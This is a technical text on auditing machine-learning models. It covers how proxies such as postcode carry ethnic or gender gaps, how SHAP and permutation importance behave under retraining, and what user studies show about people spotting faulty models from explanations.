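A model can treat two ethnic groups very differently even if ethnicity has an importance score of zero. Ethnicity may not be one of the model's inputs, or it may affect predictions through a proxy such as a postcode.

### A lending model that never sees the attribute

Suppose a bank trains a model on past decisions by its loan officers. The model has two features: whether an applicant lives in the north or the south of the city, and whether the applicant has a steady income. The bank does not give the model the applicant's ethnic group. The model learns to approve every applicant from the north, but to approve applicants from the south only if they have a steady income. This rule reproduces the officers' decisions exactly.

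There are 100 applicants from group A, most of whom live in the north, and 100 from group B, most of whom live in the south. In each group and district, half of the applicants have a steady income.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| North (approved) | 80 | 20 |
| South with a steady income (approved) | 10 | 40 |
| South without a steady income (rejected) | 10 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 90% | 60% |

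If an auditor added a column for ethnic group and shuffled it, no prediction would change. The column's partial dependence plot would be flat, and its marginal SHAP score would be zero for every applicant. Only conditional SHAP would give the column some credit, because a person's ethnic group helps predict where they live.

*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. Their code-editor add-on trained a neural network on the Adult dataset of 1994 US census records to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. Race was an input, but its SHAP importance was only 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education. Yet the demographic parity ratio for race was 0.564, which means the network predicted a high income about 56% as often for one racial group as for the other.

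Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that proxies caused the gap, but they did not test this. High incomes may also have been less common in one group, in which case even a perfect model would have had a gap. The ratio is rough because the tool divides people into two groups, while the data has five racial categories. The tool also trains its own network instead of examining the user's model, so a lender's real model could behave differently.

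### What each fairness criterion forbids

Whether the lending model is unfair depends on the fairness criterion. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) describes three standard criteria for groups: equal approval rates, equal error rates and equally reliable decisions. Raskutti and colleagues match several fairness criteria to the kind of reliance on the attribute that each forbids. The table applies both sets of criteria to the lending model, assuming that applicants with a steady income would repay a loan and the others would default.

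| Criterion | What it forbids | Lending model | Can an explanation method test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates (demographic parity) | Any statistical link between the decision and the attribute | Fails: 90% and 60% | No, compare the rates |
| Equal error rates (equalised odds) | A link that remains among people with the same true outcome | Fails: approves 80% and 20% of those who would default | No, compare the errors |
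| Equal reliability (sufficiency) | A link between the attribute and repayment among people who got the same decision | Fails: 56% and 83% of approved applicants would repay | No, compare the outcomes |
| No direct use (one form of individual fairness) | A change in the prediction when only the attribute changes | Passes | Yes, if the attribute is an input |
| Counterfactual fairness | A causal effect of the attribute, including effects through other features | Depends on why the groups live apart | Not without causal assumptions |

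For the first three criteria, an explanation method can at most divide up a gap that someone has already measured. Measuring the gap in error rates or reliability also requires the true outcomes, but a lender usually learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan.

Direct use is the easiest to test with an explanation method. The auditor changes the attribute for each person, as in an ICE curve, and checks whether the prediction changes. This test can't establish whether the model is counterfactually fair, because it holds the other features fixed. If landlords in the north had turned group B away, belonging to group B would have affected where people live, and so whether they got a loan.

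A model can also use an attribute directly without producing a gap, as the lorry model did with the empty weight. A high importance score for sex therefore doesn't show that men and women get different approval rates.

FairLint-DL's measure of direct use can flag a model that ignores protected attributes. It averages the model's prediction over all values of those attributes and scores the uncertainty of the result, so a model that gave everyone a 50% chance, whatever their age or sex, would get the worst possible score. By this measure, all 200 test cases from a well-known set of German loans were discriminatory. The tool's direct comparison of predictions is more informative. When it varied age and sex for the same person, the lowest predicted chance was on average 94% of the highest.

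A model generally cannot meet all three group criteria at once. Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants in group A would repay, and 40 of the 100 in group B. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would make no errors in either group, but it would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The auditor therefore has to choose a criterion on ethical or legal grounds.

### Measuring the gap and looking for proxies

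An audit should start with the outcomes. In the example, group B's approval rate is 0.67 times group A's. The 1978 US guidelines on hiring generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of an adverse effect. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, prefer a statistical test, which takes the number of people into account. With only ten applicants per group, nine approvals against six would give the same ratio, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

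The auditor should also compare similar applicants. In the example, the model approves everyone with a steady income, so the whole gap between the groups comes from applicants without a steady income. Among these, it approves 80% in group A and 20% in group B. An overall figure can hide such differences. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) describes an earlier study of US mortgages in which race seemed to have little influence overall but a strong influence on applications for large loans.

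The next step is to test how well the model's features predict the attribute by training a second model to predict it from them. In the example, guessing group A for everyone in the north and group B for everyone in the south is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses.

Checking each feature separately isn't enough, because several weak proxies can reveal a protected attribute in combination. Income, sector and employment history might together reveal an applicant's gender. In the German loan data, Hurlin and colleagues found no feature that was closely related to both gender and default. Most models trained without gender passed their fairness tests, but a neural network still had a significant gap in approval rates between men and women.

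The auditor can then compute importance scores for the second model to see which features reveal the attribute. Raskutti and colleagues define a proxy as a feature that carries information about the attribute that the other features lack. Under this definition, neither of two identical postcode columns would count as a proxy, so shuffling or removing related features as a group is safer.

A feature that reveals the attribute is still only a possible proxy, because the audited model may ignore it.

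### Finding the features that carry the gap

Because SHAP scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, they can also divide a gap among the features. If we average the scores within each group and subtract one group's averages from the other's, the average prediction cancels out:

gap = sum over all features of (average score in group A − average score in group B)

Scott Lundberg proposed dividing up a fairness measure with Shapley values in 2020, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes. In the lending example, the marginal version of SHAP gives these results:

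| Feature | Loss of accuracy when shuffled | Average absolute SHAP score | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| District | 25 points | 0.25 | 30 points |
| Steady income | 25 points | 0.25 | 0 points |

The two features are equally important to the model, but the district accounts for the whole gap between the groups because steady incomes are equally common in both. An ordinary importance ranking would not have singled out the district.

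A feature's share can be negative if it narrows the gap. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues compared five rules, including Shapley's, for attributing the gap between men and women to individual features, using the same census data as FairLint-DL. Under most of the rules, age and weekly working hours disadvantaged women, while marital status disadvantaged men.

They also point out that the scores within each group matter when reducing the gap. If income raises approval rates for both sexes but more for men, giving it less weight will lower both rates. If another feature helps men and harms women, giving it less weight will raise women's approval rate. The calculation doesn't show whether a feature is a legitimate reason for a difference, so someone has to judge that separately.

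Averages can hide offsetting differences. Suppose a model's SHAP scores for home ownership favour group A by ten points on average, and its scores for length of employment favour group B by ten points. The total gap is zero, although the model approves the two groups for different reasons. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) proposes a stricter standard called equal treatment, which requires SHAP scores to have the same distribution in every group. He tests for this by training a classifier to predict a person's group from their SHAP scores. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 means that the distributions differ, and the auditor can then examine which features the classifier used.

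If the scores have the same joint distribution in both groups, so do the predictions. The reverse doesn't hold, because differences in the scores can offset one another. The standard is demanding, since a model can fail it just because it uses income and one group has higher incomes.

The gap in predictions between groups can also vary with the value of a feature. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) compare predictions for people from different groups to find where the gap is large or small. Their results are not importance scores, so if the gap is widest among young applicants, for example, age need not be the cause.

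### Fixing a feature or removing it

Another approach is to remove a suspected proxy and measure the gap again. Hurlin and colleagues do this with a fairness partial dependence plot, which plots the fairness test's result, instead of the average prediction, at each value of a feature. A feature is a candidate cause of the gap if at least one value makes the gap statistically insignificant. In the lending example, setting everyone's district to the south would give both groups an approval rate of 50%.

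They tried this on a decision tree trained on the German loans without gender. The tree had a significant gap, and six of its 14 features were candidates, including whether the applicant had a telephone. Setting that feature to "none" for everyone made the gap insignificant and lowered the AUROC only from 0.839 to 0.833. Deleting a feature and retraining worked less well. The gap remained significant after they deleted credit history, probably because the new tree used related features instead. Deleting account status made the gap insignificant but lowered the AUROC to 0.673.

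The telephone result may be partly luck, because the feature was only weakly related to gender and default, and the researchers tried many features and values on the same 1,000 loans that had trained the tree. They had similar success with separate test data on 8,575 credit-card clients in Taiwan, where fixing the amount of the previous payment made one model's gap statistically insignificant and lowered its AUROC only from 0.770 to 0.767. But a statistically insignificant gap may still be real, and some values close the gap trivially. In the lending example, setting everyone's district to the north makes the model approve all 200 applicants.

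Atif and Giudici removed features and retrained instead. They trained four kinds of model on 446,902 mortgage applications from New York State in 2017 to predict rejections from 13 features, excluding race. They tested whether the models' errors followed the same pattern for two racial groups, and found a significant difference for all four models. Removing loan purpose improved their fairness score the most in every model, but the difference between the groups remained significant.

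Even that improvement may not be real, because the smaller racial group made up only 9% of applicants and the fairness score is unreliable when the groups are so unequal. In Atif and Giudici's own simulation with a 10% minority, the score improved after they deliberately made the predictions for the minority worse. Their significance test is more reliable because it corrects for group size. Its measure of the difference rose in all four models when they removed loan purpose, including from 79 to 137 in the logistic regression.

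They also removed the features one at a time. Six of the 13 describe the neighbourhood, including the size of its minority population and its typical income, so the other five can partly replace any one of them. To find out whether the neighbourhood accounts for the difference, an auditor should remove all six together. SHAP has a related weakness. *The Attribution Impossibility* warns that a proxy audit of a single model can be no more reliable than a coin flip when the proxy is strongly correlated with a legitimate feature of similar importance.

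### Proxies in a single decision

A person may also want to know whether a proxy affected their own application. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) look for a minimal set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision regardless of the other values. They then check whether only people in one protected group could have those values.

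In their example, based on the German loans, a model rates a man as a good risk. The explanation for the rating has five parts, including that he is single and wants to buy a car. It doesn't mention gender, but the data contains no single woman who wanted a car loan, so the explanation fits only men.

Sonna and Grastien also prove that whenever a proxy of this kind exists, two models can make the same decision for every realistic applicant even though only one uses the protected attribute. Deleting the attribute can therefore change a model's formula without changing the decision for any realistic applicant.

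The method depends on correct rules about which applicants are realistic. Single women do buy cars, so the rule in this example reflects a gap in the data. If such women later applied to the bank, the same explanation would no longer fit only men.

### What insurance regulators ask for

US states regulate insurance, and their regulators share guidance through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) lists what a state regulator may request when an insurer uses a random forest or boosted trees to price car or home insurance. The list is guidance, so not every item is compulsory. The appendix supplements a white paper on predictive models that, according to JD Supra, an NAIC committee adopted in December 2020.

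The appendix recommends at least one partial dependence, ALE or Shapley plot for every variable in the model. If a variable causes concern, the insurer should explain why the plotted relationship is reasonable. The regulator should also obtain a plot of variable importance and a description of how the insurer calculated it. The appendix describes both requests as necessary to begin a review. It also warns that partial dependence assumes the variables are independent.

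The appendix suggests checking possible proxies by comparing the model's average predictions with the averages in the data. The lending model would pass that check perfectly, because it reproduces the officers' past decisions. Its plots would show a large effect of district but not the different approval rates for groups A and B, which a regulator would have to request separately. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that an interested party can also make a model's explanations look neutral. An auditor should therefore not depend on them alone.

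NAIC staff also do technical reviews of pricing models for states that request them, following the process in NAIC's review manual (NAIC, 2025). About half the states have adopted NAIC's model bulletin on governing insurers' use of AI in general, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. In March 2026, twelve states began testing a set of questions for examiners, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement.

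Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes the November draft, which the working group planned to present for adoption at NAIC's meeting that month. The draft would let regulators leave out some predictive models, such as generalised linear models and fixed formulas, on the grounds that the review of insurers' price filings already covers them. It also pairs its questions with requests for documents, so examiners can check what an insurer says about its own testing.

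## Whether a finding survives retraining, resampling and a change of method

An auditor who repeats an analysis may get a different answer because of the random shuffle or sample used to compute the score, the particular model that training happened to produce, or the explanation method. To find out which, the auditor can change one of these at a time and keep the other two fixed.

### Where the variation comes from

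*The Attribution Impossibility* reports such a comparison for neural networks that classify breast tumours. The data have 30 features, which form 435 pairs. The researchers called a pair unstable if its order in the SHAP ranking flipped more than 10% of the time.

| What changed between runs | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the 50 random examples from which SHAP draws replacement values | 47 |
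| The same, with 200 random examples | 18 |
| The network (20 training runs) | 380 |

Retraining affected the results far more here than SHAP's sampling error did. The choice of method also mattered. Across 50 boosted-tree models fitted to the same data, 180 pairs were unstable under SHAP and 396 under permutation importance.

Changing the random seed doesn't always change the model. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, produces identical models for every seed if each tree uses all the rows and columns. An auditor who varied only the seed might then wrongly conclude that the ranking was stable. When the researchers fixed the seed and trained each of 50 models on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs were unstable.

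### Intervals for scores and curves

For a fixed model, the randomness of the shuffle can be avoided. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) describes a method that replaces each example's value with that of every other example in turn, which takes n(n − 1) predictions for n examples. For the six hospital patients from earlier, this takes 30 predictions and gives the illness count an importance of 8. The average over all 720 shuffles was lower, at 6.67, because a shuffle leaves one patient, on average, with their own value. With thousands of examples, the difference is negligible.

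The test examples are still a sample. To measure how much the score depends on that sample, the auditor can use the bootstrap, which means drawing n examples from the test set with replacement, recomputing the score, repeating this 1,000 times and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This interval describes one model. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) distinguishes it from an interval for the learner, meaning the whole training procedure. For that, the auditor trains k models, computes the score for each and reports

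mean ± t × s/√k

where s is the standard deviation of the k scores and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose five training runs give a feature scores of 6.1, 7.4, 5.2, 6.9 and 6.4. The mean is 6.4, s is 0.83 and t is 2.78, so the 95% interval runs from 5.4 to 7.4. It is an interval for the procedure's average score. A sixth model could easily fall outside it, and the corresponding range for one new model is 3.9 to 8.9. If the five training sets overlap, the scores are not independent and both ranges are too narrow.

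Repeating the same calculation at each grid value gives a band around the curve. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) mentions two kinds of band for partial dependence plots, one from bootstrap samples and one from refitting the model several times. Each 95% interval applies to a single grid value, so the chance that the band misses the curve somewhere can be well above 5%.

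A wide band doesn't always mean that the direction of an effect is uncertain, because retrained curves may have the same shape but different heights. An auditor who wants to know whether risk rises with age should compute the change in predicted risk between two ages for each model and put the interval around that change.

### Testing many features at once

Suppose an auditor tests 200 features, none of which helps the model predict new examples. At the usual 5% significance level, about ten of them will look important by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a level of 0.025%. With only five training runs, a feature's average score would then have to be about 12 standard errors from zero to be significant, compared with 2.8 for a single test.

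Splitting the held-out data is often more practical. The auditor looks for suspicious features in one half and tests only those few in the other. This also gives a fairer estimate of their importance, because some features reach the top of a long list with scores that are too high by chance.

### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

Retraining can change the ranking of features because many different models may predict almost equally well. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

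Correlated features are a common cause, as the earlier example with identical features showed, but they don't have to be identical. Suppose y = x1 + x2 plus noise with a variance of 1, where x1 and x2 each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. If we move an amount d of weight from x2 to x1, every prediction changes by d(x1 − x2). The variance of x1 − x2 is only 0.1, so the error rises by just 0.1d². The importance of x1 changes much more:

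| Model | Error | Error after shuffling x1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2x1 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| 2x2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the whole range, which they call model class reliance:

1. Choose a class of models, such as all linear models, and a reference model that predicts well.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, and keep every model in the class whose error is at most ε above the reference model's.
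3. For each of these models, divide the error after shuffling the feature by the error before.
4. Report the lowest and highest ratios.

In the example, with x1 + x2 as the reference and ε = 0.1, the range for x1 is about 1 to 8.1. If the top of a range is close to 1, no good model in the class relies much on the feature. If the bottom is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on it.

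The class usually contains infinitely many models, so step 3 can't be done by trying them one by one. Fisher and colleagues find the extremes by optimisation. They give procedures for linear models and for kernel models, which predict from an example's similarity to a set of reference examples. They leave the problem open for neural networks.

The researchers applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Outsiders can't inspect its formula, but the scores of many defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. The researchers trained kernel models to predict the scores of 3,373 defendants from five features, and allowed errors up to about 10% above the reference model's. Across these models, the importance of race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. The combined importance of age, number of earlier offences and whether the charge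 was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Bootstrap intervals widened these ranges to 1.00–1.73 and 1.62–3.96.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex probably matter less to COMPAS than the other three features. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one of their accurate models relies on race, sex and their unmeasured proxies as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check. We also can't infer much about fairness from the conclusion, because the number of earlier offences may be a proxy for race if the police arrest some groups more often.

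An auditor needs the range when the model is out of reach, as here, or when the developers have yet to choose one. If the range starts at 1, developers can avoid a suspicious feature with little loss of accuracy, because at least one model does without it. The range also matters to scientists who want to draw conclusions about the world from a model. But for a deployed model, the relevant score is its own. If a hospital already uses the model 2x1, and x1 is a scanner number, the predictions for its patients depend on the scanner number, even though the developers could have used the model 2x2 instead.

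### An impossibility result for correlated features

*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this instability into a theorem about rankings. It defines three properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking places j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking places one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

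Suppose that training can produce one model in which j scores higher than k and another in which k scores higher than j. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is stable, it has the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model in which k scores higher. A ranking therefore cannot be complete, stable and faithful at once.

The proof is correct, and the researchers also checked it by computer, but it follows almost directly from the definitions. The more substantial claim is that ordinary training produces both orders. For that to happen, the features must be about equally important as well as highly correlated. In the boosted-tree models of breast tumours, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly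 different importance, and its order flipped in 2%. In a set of 32,581 consumer loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public data sets. They called a data set unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 switched order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

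The researchers consider 68% a lower bound, because 20 models will miss some unstable pairs. But the definition also produces false alarms. A pair whose true flip rate is 5% will flip in three or more of 20 models about 8% of the time. In a data set with 100 such pairs, about eight would exceed the threshold by chance, and one is enough for the data set to count as having an unstable pair. This may explain part of the difference between small and large data sets.

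The proposed remedy, DASH, trains many models and averages each feature's SHAP importance over them. It gives up completeness by reporting a tie when two features' averages are too close to separate. To test for a tie, it computes the difference between the two features' scores in each model and divides the mean difference by its standard error. A result below 1.96 counts as a tie. The paper recommends five models for this check, but with so few, the correct threshold from the t-distribution is 2.78.

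Reliably ranking two features of similar importance can take many models. If Δ is the average difference in their importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference between models, keeping the flip rate below 5% requires averaging about 2.71σ²/Δ² models. For the perimeter and area of the nuclei, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives 120 models. Averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate only from 45% to 30%. The paper reports a flip rate of zero when averaging 50 models, but this is probably an artefact, because the study had only 50 models and any two averages of 50 would have used the same ones.

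### Is a single-model fairness audit a coin flip?

An average over models describes the training procedure, not the model in use. If training produces the models 2x1 and 2x2 equally often, DASH gives x1 and x2 equal importance, although each model ignores one of them. The paper acknowledges this limitation and, for debugging, recommends reporting the deployed model's own SHAP scores with a warning about instability.

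The distinction matters for the paper's claim that a SHAP audit for proxies is a coin flip if it examines a single model. Suppose that x1 is a postcode and x2 is income. An audit that flags a model when the postcode ranks above income will flag half of all training runs, and these are exactly the models that use the postcode. The randomness comes from the training, which ends before the audit begins. Two auditors who examine different training runs can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right, while two who examine the same model with enough data will agree.

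The claim does hold for conclusions about the procedure. A regulator who approves a lender's training method after examining one model has learned little about the next model, so a lender that retrains monthly needs a new audit each time. Even for a fixed model, ranking a proxy against a legitimate feature by importance is a poor test of fairness. In the earlier lending example, district and income were equally important, but district accounted for the whole gap between the groups.

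US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, but those reasons can depend partly on chance in the model's training. In a simulation with 25 models and 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason differed between models for 43% of the applicants. Averaging across the models made the reasons stable, but an averaged reason might name a feature that hardly affected the model that made the decision.

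### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees mostly compared the top five to ten features, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the scores themselves could not be compared across methods.

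The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement is the share that also have the same position in both rankings. If one method's top three are age, income and debt, and another's are income, age and savings, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0.

They then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk groups from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked segments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

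Some of this disagreement is legitimate. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the feature's value agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. For the model f = 3x1 + x2, where both features average zero, an example with x1 = 0 and x2 = 2 has gradients of 3 and 1, so x1 ranks first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 0 and 2, so x2 ranks first. A small change in x1 would affect the prediction more than the same change in x2, but x2 accounts for all of the difference between this prediction and the prediction at the baseline.

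Practitioners rarely settled disagreements by asking which question they wanted to answer. In a second study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When they thought a pair disagreed, they often chose one explanation because its method had a good reputation (33%), because it matched their intuition (32%) or because they considered LIME and SHAP better for tabular data (23%). Of the 14 who said they met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve them and two proposed measuring how faithful the explanations were to the model. Intuition is a particularly bad guide in an audit because it favours explanations that make the model look sensible.

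### Measuring reliability

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for how stable an explanation is. The score is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance the explanation moves when small changes are made, so an explanation that never moves scores 1. Separate versions cover noise in the input, duplicated features, retraining, shifts in the data and changes over time.

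The score depends on the distance measure. If Δ is 0.25 for attributions in days, the score is 0.8. Converting the same attributions to hours raises Δ to 6 and lowers the score to 0.14, unless the distance measure ignores scale. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same distance measure.

A stable explanation can also be inaccurate. A method that gave every feature the same score for every prediction would be perfectly stable but useless. Sengupta and colleagues say that their score should complement tests of faithfulness, not replace them. Mutual information was among the most reliable measures in their experiments, although they included it only as a reference because it doesn't explain individual predictions.

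A score for stability across retraining can be low even when the explanations are correct. If x1 and x2 are nearly equal, the models 2x1 and 2x2 make similar predictions from different features, so a faithful explanation has to change when retraining replaces one model with the other. In that case, a low score is a reason to examine each new model separately, not to distrust the explanation method.

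### Why agreement can be weak evidence

If two methods each flag a harmless feature 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will both flag it only 4% of the time. If the same flaw causes all the errors, they will both flag it 20% of the time, so checking one method against the other doesn't reduce false alarms.

Popular methods share several of the flaws described earlier. Ordinary permutation importance, partial dependence and the common version of SHAP can all use impossible combinations of feature values. A network's reaction to blacked-out patches can distort the results of both LIME and Kernel SHAP. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Multiplying gradients by the feature's value misses a cue whose value is zero, such as a black marker on an X-ray, and so does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

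Some agreement between methods would also occur by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, and two random choices of five would share 71% of their features on average. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that 97% of the pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance. But 91% of all pairs were unstable under permutation importance, so most of that overlap would have occurred by chance.

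Developers can also train a model so that different explanation methods agree about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to adjust the amount of disagreement during training. If developers have done this, the agreement is partly a result of the training objective, and an auditor should give it less weight.

Agreement between methods is more informative when they have different weaknesses. If a suspicious feature in the deployed model scores high under both ordinary shuffling and an ALE-based measure, which hardly extrapolates, extrapolation is unlikely to explain the result.

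## What people notice when they are shown explanations

An accurate and stable explanation exposes a fault only if the reader recognises that something is wrong. Several research groups have tested this by giving people explanations of faulty models and recording what they noticed.

### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 US census records to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model, whose curves they could read directly, and five had SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The researchers had planted four faults in the data and asked each participant about the affected features. They counted a fault as found if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion, or mentioned a need for more tests.

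| What the researchers did to the data | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average, as if filling in missing values | 4 of 11 |
| Included education twice, under two names | 3 of 11 |
| Grouped weekly working hours into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Split federal employees among three categories that meant the same thing | 1 of 11 |

On average, each person found one fault out of four, even though the questions pointed to the right features. The paper's average is 2.5 issues out of six, because it also counts two questions that people could answer without spotting anything odd in the plots. Ten participants doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today. Eight realised that explanations of 20 misclassified people were not enough to show how to improve the model.

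The false ages created a spike in the predictions at age 38. One participant saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result matched SHAP's and concluded that nothing was wrong. The results were almost certain to match, because the error was in the data. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

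The study had no group without plots, so it can't show whether the plots helped or did harm. A follow-up survey of 197 practitioners included a comparison group, who saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion about it and rated it just as ready for use. Across all the groups, about two-thirds considered the model ready, and fewer than 6% could say accurately what the scores in a local explanation meant.

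People with more experience of machine learning gave the model lower ratings. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the role of experience. They gave SHAP plots of a Titanic survival model to 12 experts and 11 novices. The novices followed the plots and rarely checked them against anything else. The experts started from their own hypotheses and used the plots selectively. Novices answered 81% of the questions about the data and model correctly and experts 74%, but with such small groups the difference could easily be due to chance.

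Several experts noticed signs that the model had overfitted to unusual passengers, but they blamed SHAP and used it less. Only two recognised that the plots had revealed a possible fault in the data or the model. The study didn't measure how many faults people found, but it supports the 2020 result that beginners take plots at face value. It also suggests that experience doesn't reliably solve the problem.

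### Showing people the whole formula

A plot shows only part of a model, so people might do better if they could see the complete formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the model's coefficients. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

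The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the coefficients of a model with only two features were the best at guessing its predictions. Yet people who saw coefficients corrected the model's price for the unusual apartment less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower apartment prices, gave the same result. For another unusual apartment, whose true price was known, people without a model made smaller errors than people who had one.

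In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer affected how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the price less than people who didn't. Both groups corrected more when they were warned, and the difference between them essentially disappeared.

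The researchers think the coefficients overloaded people with information and made them overlook the strange apartment. The results of the warning experiment fit this explanation well. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction just before giving their own estimate, so those who guessed accurately may also have stayed close to that high number.

### Clinicians and a biased diagnostic model

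Hospital clinicians know much more about their patients' illnesses than most people know about New York apartments. In a 2023 randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether this knowledge helps. They showed 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states the symptoms, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to diagnose the cause. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

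The clinicians diagnosed two patients on their own, with an accuracy of 73.0%. They then diagnosed six more while seeing a model's predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted parts of the X-ray. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
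|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations seem to have recovered about two points of the loss, but the 95% interval for this benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study can't rule out a useful effect. But even at the top of the interval, more than a third of the loss would remain.

In the planted-cue tests, the heatmaps often failed to reveal the fault because they looked much the same for clean and faulty networks. The heatmaps shown to the clinicians did contain evidence of the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But the clinicians had been asked to diagnose patients, not to audit the model, and three biased cases gave them little chance to notice a pattern. An auditor who looks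 at hundreds of heatmaps might do better.

Later research on medical images hasn't overturned this result. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The further gain with heatmaps was not statistically significant.

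Some studies with positive results don't test whether explanations help people find faults. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants saw only correct advice. With this design, anything that persuades people to agree with the model raises their accuracy, even if it would also persuade them to accept wrong advice.

### Why a faulty model can look reasonable

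Many participants treated whatever they saw as support for the model. In the census survey, one approved of the model's higher income predictions for widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit. In the Titanic study, a novice remembered a plot backwards, as showing that men were more likely to survive, and then judged that one passenger's explanation fitted this pattern. Similarly, the practitioners Krishna and colleagues studied settled disagreements between methods by choosing the explanation that matched their intuition.

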